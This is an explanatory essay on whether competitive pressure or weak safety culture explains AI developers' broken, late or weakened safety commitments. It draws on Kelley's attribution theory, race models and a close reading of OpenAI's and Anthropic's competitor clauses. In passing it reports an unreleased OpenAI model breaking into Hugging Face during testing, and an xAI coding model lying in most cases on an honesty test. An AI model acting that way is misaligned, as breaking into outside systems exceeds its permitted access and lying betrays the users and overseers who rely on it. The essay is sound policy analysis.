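# Does competition explain why AI developers fail to keep their safety commitments?

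## What is a commitment lapse, and what could explain one?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, have published promises about how they will test their models, what they will disclose and when they will hold a model back. They have not kept all of these promises. Some observers blame managers and staff at the companies for caring too little about safety. Others blame the market, because a company that waits for a safety test can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

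Either a situational or a dispositional explanation could fit OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1, a family of three models for software developers, on 14 April 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI published no safety report and said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The next day, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On a situational explanation, which attributes conduct to the circumstances of the moment, OpenAI skipped the report because it was selling into a crowded market, as most companies in its position would have done. On a dispositional explanation, which attributes conduct to stable traits of the organization, OpenAI skipped the report because its people give such work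 a low priority, and they would have done so under less competitive pressure too.

### What the companies promised

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to do, or not do, something for safety. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, made eight such promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The promises, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and publishing a report on each significant new release, with the safety evaluations that the company ran. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments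 to the White House?* that, for the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed this threshold to the signatory's own most advanced model. They also note that the commitments included no penalties or monitoring.

Sixteen developers went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They could change their approach if they explained the changes publicly. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published two months before the GPT-4.1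 release, reaffirmed the company's summit pledges.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are rules that tie dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability (enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm) needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability (enough to open new routes to severe harm) also needs them during development. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting a deployment.

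Whether OpenAI broke a commitment with GPT-4.1 depends on what "frontier" means. The White House wording covers models more powerful overall than any on the market. Willison reported that the GPT-4.1 models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks, which is a much narrower achievement, so OpenAI probably had a defence under that wording. The missing report is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own promise. In the post of 15 April, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release, and its examples of past releases included Operator and o3-mini as well as GPT-4.5, which gave readers some reason to expect a report on GPT-4.1. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Goldman and Kahn interviewed, criticized the focus on "frontier" models because companies had used technical definitions of the term to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful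 new models.

### Breaches, late deliverables and weakened promises

A lapse is a commitment that a developer breaks, meets late, or weakens by revision before it would have applied.

A breach is conduct that contradicts a commitment in force. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that xAI's Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher, who draws on the work of the watchdog group The Midas Project, thinks the risk of losing control is if anything greater with software that acts on its own.

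The framework itself was late. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but in February 2025 it had only a draft, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. It missed its own 10 May deadline for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*) and published the August text more than three months late. Developers sometimes don't deliver promised work at all. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, could find no system card, the customary safety report on a new model. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the company gave no details of the results.

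Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 is an example of weakening. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund report that the new version dropped this commitment and recast some demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and that the old promise had always been conditional because of an escape clause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had chosen to "restructure the RSP before we reach these higher levels", which comes close to defining this kind of lapse. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, but only changes that relax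 a promise count as weakening.

A weakened commitment needs explaining as much as a broken one, because it gives less protection when it is needed than the company had led people to expect. Some people, though, would not call it a failure when a company openly revises a commitment. CyberScoop reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought it better for the company to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, though he wanted OpenAI to be clearer about the removal. Williams and Freund reach a similar view of Anthropic. The Seoul text also allows for changes that a company explains.

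Gallagher sorts the cases differently, into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. Evasion, where a company reads its own wording narrowly, is best treated as a disputed breach. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classified as High in cybersecurity. In the safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous. Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear, and no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. Vague promises make the problem worse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gives the example of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. A scheme that excludes many flaws in the models themselves arguably still satisfies the commitment.

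Different kinds of lapse also have different plausible causes. A company can miss a deadline because a small team was busy with something else. Rewriting a policy usually takes senior managers weeks or months, so a rival's launch a few days earlier cannot explain the change, though years of competition might.

### Culture, climate and pressure

Safety culture means the lasting shared values and habits that govern how an organization treats safety. Outsiders cannot observe values directly, and a company can easily claim values it doesn't act on. Dov Zohar, an organizational psychologist who studied factory workers, used a narrower concept called safety climate, which is the priority that staff see given to safety when it competes with production. The evidence for it is what managers do when the two conflict. If an evaluation team asks for two more weeks and managers keep the original launch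 date, staff learn something about the company's priorities that they couldn't have learned from a mission statement. They learn very little if the tests finish a month before the launch, because managers didn't have to choose between safety and the schedule.

On this definition, a company's culture is visible only under pressure. If a company has never had to choose between safety and a launch, observers can't tell whether its culture is good or bad. This makes competition and weak culture harder to separate as explanations than they first appear, since pressure may expose a weak culture. Showing that a company was under pressure therefore doesn't rule out its culture as a cause of the lapse. That would take evidence that companies with strong cultures also lapse under the same pressure.

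Pressure needs an equally strict definition, because anyone can find some pressure behind a decision after the fact. Competitive pressure is what a company expects to lose by moving more slowly than its rivals, including customers, staff and investment. Outsiders can't see those expectations, but they can see most of the grounds for them, such as how many days ago a rival released a comparable model, how far the company trails on the benchmarks that buyers watch, how easily customers can switch, and whether researchers are leaving for competitors. Funding pressure is the need to satisfy current or prospective investors, lenders or large customers in order to keep operating or growing. Outsiders can judge it from, for example, the months of cash left at the current rate of spending, an open funding round, or large payments due for computing capacity. Either pressure can occur without the other,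 since a company with plenty of cash may face a rival's launch, and one without a close rival may still run short of money.

For both, an investigator has to record the pressure before checking whether a lapse followed. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the lapse itself is used as evidence that the company was under pressure.

### Kelley's covariation test

Attribution theory is the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. In 1967 Harold Kelley, one of its founders, set out a test for whether a behaviour is caused by the person or the situation. Suppose a driver brakes hard at a junction. If nearly every driver brakes hard there, she seldom does so elsewhere, and she does it each time she passes, the junction is the likely cause. Kelley called these three comparisons consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. If other drivers pass smoothly while she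 brakes hard on every road, the likely cause is her driving. If we replace the driver with a developer, and the junction with a rival's launch or a shortage of money, the two explanations predict the following.

| Comparison | Question | If pressure drives lapses | If weak safety culture drives lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Do other developers lapse in the same situation? | Yes, most of them, whatever their culture | No, developers with stronger cultures keep their commitments |
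| Distinctiveness | Does this developer lapse only in that situation? | Yes, it keeps its commitments when rivals are quiet and money is plentiful | No, it also lapses in calm periods and on promises that cost little |
| Consistency | Does it lapse repeatedly? | Yes, whenever the pressure returns, even under new managers | Yes, for as long as the same managers and habits remain |

Consistency does little to distinguish the two explanations, since both predict repeated lapses unless the management changes. It is more useful for identifying accidental lapses. A developer that lapses once, and never again under similar conditions, may just have lost a key employee at a bad time.

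Zohar's definition also makes distinctiveness somewhat less informative. If a weak culture shows only when safety competes with production, a developer with a weak culture may lapse only under pressure, just as the situational explanation predicts. Lapses in calm times on promises that are easy to keep would still be evidence of a weak culture, but their absence would not rule one out. Choosing between the explanations therefore depends mostly on consensus, that is, on whether developers under equal pressure behave alike.

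People in the industry already argue in these terms without using Kelley's vocabulary. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's silence about Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with what other major labs did. That is a judgement of character based on low consensus. Seven months later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended his own company's revision by citing its circumstances. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Both men may be right. But people tend to explain a rival's failings by character and their own by circumstances, so neither statement is strong evidence without a count of cases.

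Counting how many companies lapsed is difficult. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites a civil society tracker of the Seoul commitments. After the February 2025 deadline, the tracker listed six of the sixteen original signatories as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short. Since all sixteen had made the same promise with the same deadline, the split suggests low consensus, which would favor culture as the explanation. But the signatories included Samsung Electronics and IBM alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies hardly faced the same rivals or investors. The result also depends on how the lapse is described. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI had both released models before their system cards. Late reports were therefore fairly common among the leading developers in 2025, while publishing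 no report at all for a flagship model was much rarer.

The leading developers might also all share a weak culture, in which case they would lapse together and consensus would be high even without shared pressure. Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn, blamed OpenAI's April 2025 changes on "the technology sector's hubris", a disposition that belongs to a whole industry. Comparing AI developers with one another at a single moment cannot distinguish a shared culture from shared pressure. Observing the same developers as pressure rises and falls might, and so might comparing them with other industries.

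### What depends on the answer

If pressure from rivals and investors drives lapses, a developer's lapse record would mostly reflect how much pressure it had faced, making the record a poor measure of its culture. A company with no lapses may just have faced little pressure. Common rules for all developers would help more than replacing a company's managers, because the new managers would face the same choice. Gallagher leans toward the pressure explanation and writes that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Williams and Freund argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

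If company culture causes lapses, customers, recruits and regulators could use a developer's record to judge how careful it is, and new leadership could improve that record. Common rules would then achieve less than their supporters hope, at least where developers write the details. Gallagher explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. A company with little regard for safety could therefore comply by promising very little.

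## How could competition alone lead a careful company to lapse?

A company can care about safety and make a promise in good faith, then find as the launch date approaches that it would lose more by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Researchers have used game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this happens. In the main models of AI races, all the companies have the same aims and lose equally from a disaster. If they cut safety, the reason must be their circumstances, so these models are the clearest form of the situational explanation.

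### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect these odds, because only the first AI counts.

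Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain per unit of safety cut is s × e/μ. Its expected loss per unit is 1/n, because the extra risk of disaster matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that value is above 1.

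When μ is 2, meaning capability can vary by twice as much as safety, two teams with the maximum enmity take full precautions. Five such teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. A team in a large field will probably lose, so it will probably never suffer from the extra risk it takes. Halving the enmity among the five teams raises their safety level to 0.8 and reduces the probability of disaster to 20%.

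More information about capabilities also raises the risk of disaster in most cases. With two hostile teams and μ still at 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to make up the difference by cutting precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes more risk the closer the second-place team is.

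Two of these results have exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters enough. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little.

Enmity is the only quantity in the model that could fit either explanation, because it might reflect a circumstance, such as how much more the winner earns, or something closer to a trait, such as how much managers distrust a rival. The model also has no promises, customers or second race, so it explains why a team would take risks but does little to explain why a company would break its word.

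### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied similar reasoning to commercial products in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Testing takes money and time, and delay is especially harmful to a company if the first to market gains an advantage. Drug companies benefit from speed too, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that customers, courts and regulators make them bear more of the losses from their failures. They argued that these incentives were weaker for AI, since buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

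The result can be a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them developed responsibly, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. A company is more willing to cooperate when it thinks its rivals are likely to do the same, when everyone gains a lot from joint restraint, or when it would lose little by being careful alone. It is also more willing when it would gain little by exploiting a careful rival, or when the outcome would be very bad if everyone cut corners.

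Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, though they call this a kind of worst case and don't find it plausible. They also note that companies may underinvest in safety without foreseeing the consequences, in which case no one has made the calculation that the theory describes.

### Two firms that promised eight weeks of testing

An invented example shows how the problem applies to a safety commitment. Two firms have each promised to test a new model for eight weeks before releasing it. Being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 40. If both firms keep the promise, or both break it, each has an even chance of being first and expects 70 before any loss of reputation. If only one breaks it, that firm is certain to be first. A firm that breaks the promise loses 15 through damage to its reputation. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

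| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its promise | 70 | 40 |
| Firm breaks its promise | 85 | 55 |

A firm does better by breaking its promise whatever its rival does. It gets 85 instead of 70 if the rival keeps its promise, and 55 instead of 40 if the rival breaks it. The other firm reasons the same way, so both break their promises and get 55 each, when both would have got 70 by keeping them. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or indifferent to safety. Each would gladly keep its promise if that made the other do the same.

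Breaking the promise moves a firm either from an even chance of winning to certain victory or from certain defeat to an even chance. Either change is worth half the gap of 60 between the prizes, so a firm gains by breaking the promise whenever the total cost of doing so is below 30.

Suppose that breaking a promise also has an internal cost, k, which represents the firm's safety culture. This cost might include good engineers resigning or the managers' own reluctance, and it is larger where people at the firm take safety more seriously. The total cost of a breach is then 15 + k. A firm with k = 5 breaks its promise and a firm with k = 20 keeps it, even though they face the same market, so culture explains the difference between them.

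The market determines how strong a firm's culture has to be for it to keep its promise. If second place becomes worth 80, the gap falls to 20, and half of that is 10. The reputational loss of 15 is then enough to make even a firm with k = 0 keep its promise. If the gap instead grows to 200, only firms with k above 85 keep theirs. A situational explanation can therefore accept that companies at the frontier differ in culture, as long as the pressure there is greater than those differences.

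The firm that holds out also gets less than its rival. With the original prizes, a firm with k = 20 gets 40 at each launch, while a rival with k = 0 gets 85. After a few launches like that, the firm may have trouble raising money, and its next promise will be harder to keep.

### Whether eight weeks decide who wins

The example assumes that eight weeks change a firm's chance of being first by 50 percentage points. If they changed it by only 10 points, the firm would gain 6 and lose 15 by breaking its promise. It would break even at 25 points. For a company whose model is far better or far worse than its rival's, the change might be well below 25 points, since testing wouldn't alter how customers ranked the two.

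Being first may not be worth much either. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They limit their argument to markets where being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They add that AI development may have no end point. In that case companies compete to stay ahead, and the incentive to hurry is strongest when the gap between them is small.

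People seem to respond to their position in a race. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Temperament would be unlikely to explain this under rules like those in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes a two-player race game. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. A player can fall behind only by choosing safety more often than the opponent, so a later switch to unsafe choices would be a response to the situation. However, players in a laboratory game have no colleagues or public promises to consider, so the effect may differ in size at companies.

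### The "race to the top"

Competition could also favor safety. If customers prefer safer models, a developer with strict commitments wins business, and its rivals have to copy the commitments to keep up. People in the industry call this a race to the top. In the example, suppose that a firm gains more than 15 in extra sales by keeping its promise. Breaking the promise would lose those sales and raise the total loss from a breach above 30, so both firms would test for the full eight weeks, even though their characters haven't changed.

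*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly supports this idea. In its model, one company provides a language model and several firms compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. But the provider may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. Frontier developers are in the provider's position whenever other firms build on their models, so the theory gives more reason to worry about their safety investment than about their customers'.

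Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces reinforce legal liability when a product harms its users, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm everyone else. A company also has less reason to prevent damage so large that it could never pay for it. A company whose chatbot insults customers loses sales, but one whose model helps a stranger build a weapon may not lose any until the harm is done. Frontier safety frameworks deal mostly with the second kind of danger. The race-to-the-top theory is therefore weakest for the most important commitments, and Anthropic has since stated that such a race did not materialize.

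### Repeated launches and what rivals can see

Because companies launch models repeatedly, they can punish a breach at later launches. Suppose the two firms keep their promises until one of them cheats, after which both break their promises for good. A firm that cheats gains 15 now and loses 15 at every later launch. It is no better off cheating if it values each launch at least 50% as much as the one before. If the rival discovers the breach only after a second launch, and the reputational damage stays the same, this threshold rises to about 71%. Funding pressure matters even if the competition hasn't changed, because a company that may run out of cash before its next launch has little reason to protect future cooperation.

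Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze the same possibility much more fully. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome among the strategies Fudenberg and Koh focus on. If the risk is high, a firm gains by slowing down even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last.

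The intermediate case weakens the purely situational explanation. In one numerical example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, if the rival races throughout. If both expect restraint, the same two firms can hold back indefinitely in the same market, and if they start level, both would prefer to. Their conduct therefore depends on what they expect of each other as well as on the pressure they face. For Kelley's consensus comparison, this means two groups of companies could behave differently under equal pressure without having different safety cultures.

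Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information than the 2013 model does. In the 2013 model, the teams race only once, and knowing that a rival is close encourages the leader to take risks. When firms can respond to each other over time, visibility lets them detect cheating before the cheat has built a large lead. If firms hide their internal AI models, restraint is harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies and report on unreleased models could help firms detect cheating sooner.

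A company that slows down alone achieves much less than companies that slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs as AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this transition takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that set a common share of computing power for research would extend the transition to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided that the total hazard at a given pace stays the same.

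Gan separates two reasons why labs race. Each lab bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving early. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared danger would explain turning down that month only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the prize must explain the rest. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, and set the pull of the prize so that the labs would choose the racing speed he had assumed. His result therefore estimates how strong that pull must be if labs race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

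### Companies help to create the race

All of these models start with companies already in the race. In practice, companies choose which markets to enter and how much money to raise, and managers who promise investors that they will lead the industry have more to lose by coming second. A company may therefore break a safety commitment under real pressure that its earlier choices helped to create. Those choices could reflect its culture, even if almost any company would have broken the commitment by the time of the launch.

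Some developers have considered cooperating instead of competing. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Rivals could also agree to test models jointly, or to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American antitrust law may deter such agreements, since a joint pause can look like a deal to restrict output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter them. This somewhat supports the situational explanation, because companies that would prefer to cooperate may believe the law prevents it.

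### What surveyed experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from many countries to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Participants rated the severity of each risk over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

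Competitive dynamics received an average of 3.49, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest on the list. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics if organizations and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

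These figures are averages of expert opinion, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as calibrated frequencies. They are also only indirect evidence about lapses, because the definition of competitive dynamics already assumes that racing leads to unsafe releases and includes races between states. A participant could therefore rate the risk highly while believing that company culture explains most broken promises. The experts were more hopeful about a second scenario, in which governments and companies adopt practical safeguards. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe in that scenario, but competitive dynamics was not one of them.

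## What do companies' own safety rules say about rivals?

Some developers' frontier safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, a passage that lets the developer change its requirements because of what rivals do. The theory of racing predicts that even careful companies would want such a clause. But a company that cared little about safety would want one too, because it makes the promise easier to escape, so the existence of a clause is weak evidence for the theory. The details are more informative, especially what a rival must do to trigger the clause, who checks that this has happened, and how much the developer may then change its requirements.

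### OpenAI's marginal risk section

The clause OpenAI announced the day after it released GPT-4.1 is section 4.3, "Marginal risk", of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk other developers' systems already create. If a rival's model already helps anyone plan a cyberattack, a second model that gives the same help probably adds less danger than the first did.

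The clause applies when another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. This is somewhat broader than OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned only a release. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a forecast that a rival is about to do it isn't enough. The section doesn't explain how OpenAI would confirm it, which could be difficult if the rival's model is still internal.

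OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must publicly acknowledge the change. And it must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

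One commentator, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the section because a promise to announce a change and back it with evidence was better than no promise, and because the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But the commentator didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, and doubted that the framework could constrain the company. Its central standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't state a level of assurance, and a rule this vague gives a company less need of an exception.

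OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Section 4.2 covers ordinary deployment decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to senior management. It considers the model's capability, the threat, the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline risk, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them.

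None of the three conditions applies to this review. Suppose the group would normally reject a set of safeguards as too weak, but accepts it because two rivals already offer similar models with less protection. OpenAI wouldn't have formally lowered its requirement, so it would have nothing to acknowledge under section 4.3, and section 4.2 wouldn't require it to stay more protective than either rival. The framework doesn't explain how the two sections fit together. The wording of 4.2 doesn't require an allowance for rivals to meet the conditions in 4.3, though a strict reader could argue that any such allowance must.

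Rivals have less influence on the earlier question of whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguards. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help that tools available in 2021 gave, so it can't cite a rival's 2026 model to argue that its own falls below the threshold.

### How low the clause would let safeguards fall

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI requires a 10 while a rival releases an equally dangerous model with a 4. The "more protective" condition alone would let OpenAI drop to any level above 4. If a third developer then released a model with a 2, OpenAI could drop to just above 2, and so could the first rival if it had the same clause. Both would still be more protective than the third developer, but the minimum for both would now depend on the least careful of the three.

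Whether the overall-risk condition prevents this depends on how easily people who want to misuse a model can switch to another. If safeguards at level 10 stop every attempt at misuse, and each point below 10 lets another tenth of attempts succeed, then six in ten succeed at level 4. If there are 100 attempts, all on a rival's model at level 4, 60 succeed whether OpenAI is at 10 or 5. OpenAI could then halve its safeguards and still meet the condition, because they weren't preventing any harm.

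Now suppose that 20 of the 100 attempts are possible only with OpenAI's model, perhaps because it is better at the task. With OpenAI at 10, the other 80 attempts produce 48 successes. If OpenAI drops to 5, ten of its 20 succeed too, and the total rises by 21% to 58. The condition should rule out that drop. If OpenAI drops only to 9, two more attempts succeed and the total rises by about 4%. The framework gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether this was one.

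Small increases can also add up. If five developers each made a change that let two more attempts succeed, the total would again rise from 48 to 58, yet each developer could honestly judge its own contribution minor. The condition would prevent this only if each developer counted the others' likely reactions among the effects of its own decision.

Real safeguards can't be ranked on a single scale, which makes comparing them with a rival's even harder. A company might have better filters against malicious users than its rival but worse protection against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI would have to decide which mattered more, and it would usually know much less about the rival's safeguards than about its own.

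### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked section 4.3. Any use of it should be easy to find because the clause requires a public acknowledgement. Allowances under section 4.2 are harder to detect because OpenAI may redact or summarize the reasoning it promises to publish for major deployments.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the announcement and named two events behind the decision. OpenAI had found that Astra, then its next major model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event was a rival's launch, so this revision fits poorly with the idea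 that developers rewrite their rules mainly because of competitors. The content of the new rules will matter more than what prompted them, though, since a company can also use an incident to loosen its rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical under the existing framework and needed stronger safeguards. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described new safety reviews at each stage of development. The company seems not to have published a replacement framework by then, so we don't know whether the competitor clause will survive.

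OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is a second set of rules, covering the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI must add further measures before deploying the model, with no exception for careless rivals. An adjustment under section 4.3 might therefore release OpenAI from its voluntary standard but not from its legal one. But the company has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable, and it may draw on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models, so it could use marginal risk reasoning there too.

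### Anthropic's promise before 2026

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic still promised to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, subject to the escape clause that Williams and Freund noted. The 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold and this created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

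Anthropic therefore already had a clause much like OpenAI's when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic described the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description fits the main commitment but leaves out the exception.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan made a shorter version of this argument when he defended the change in TIME.

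Anthropic also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. The old exception applied only if a rival had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. Version 3.0 freed Anthropic from the general promise to pause before either had happened. An explanation based on competition therefore has to account for why Anthropic acted in advance. One possible reason is that a company can explain a change more calmly before it has to choose between pausing and losing its position. A less flattering possibility is that a company that waited might find that the exception's conditions were never quite met.

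The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model present a strong argument that the model won't make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. This would probably require security that could withstand well-resourced attackers. On its own, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

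Section 4.3 of OpenAI's policy lets the company lower a general requirement when a rival is careless. Anthropic removed its own general requirement. Under Appendix A of its policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", Anthropic will reinstate something similar if rivals are careful or far behind.

| Situation | OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Anthropic's policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
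| A rival has a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions | No duty to delay, but extra reporting if it relies on marginal risk |
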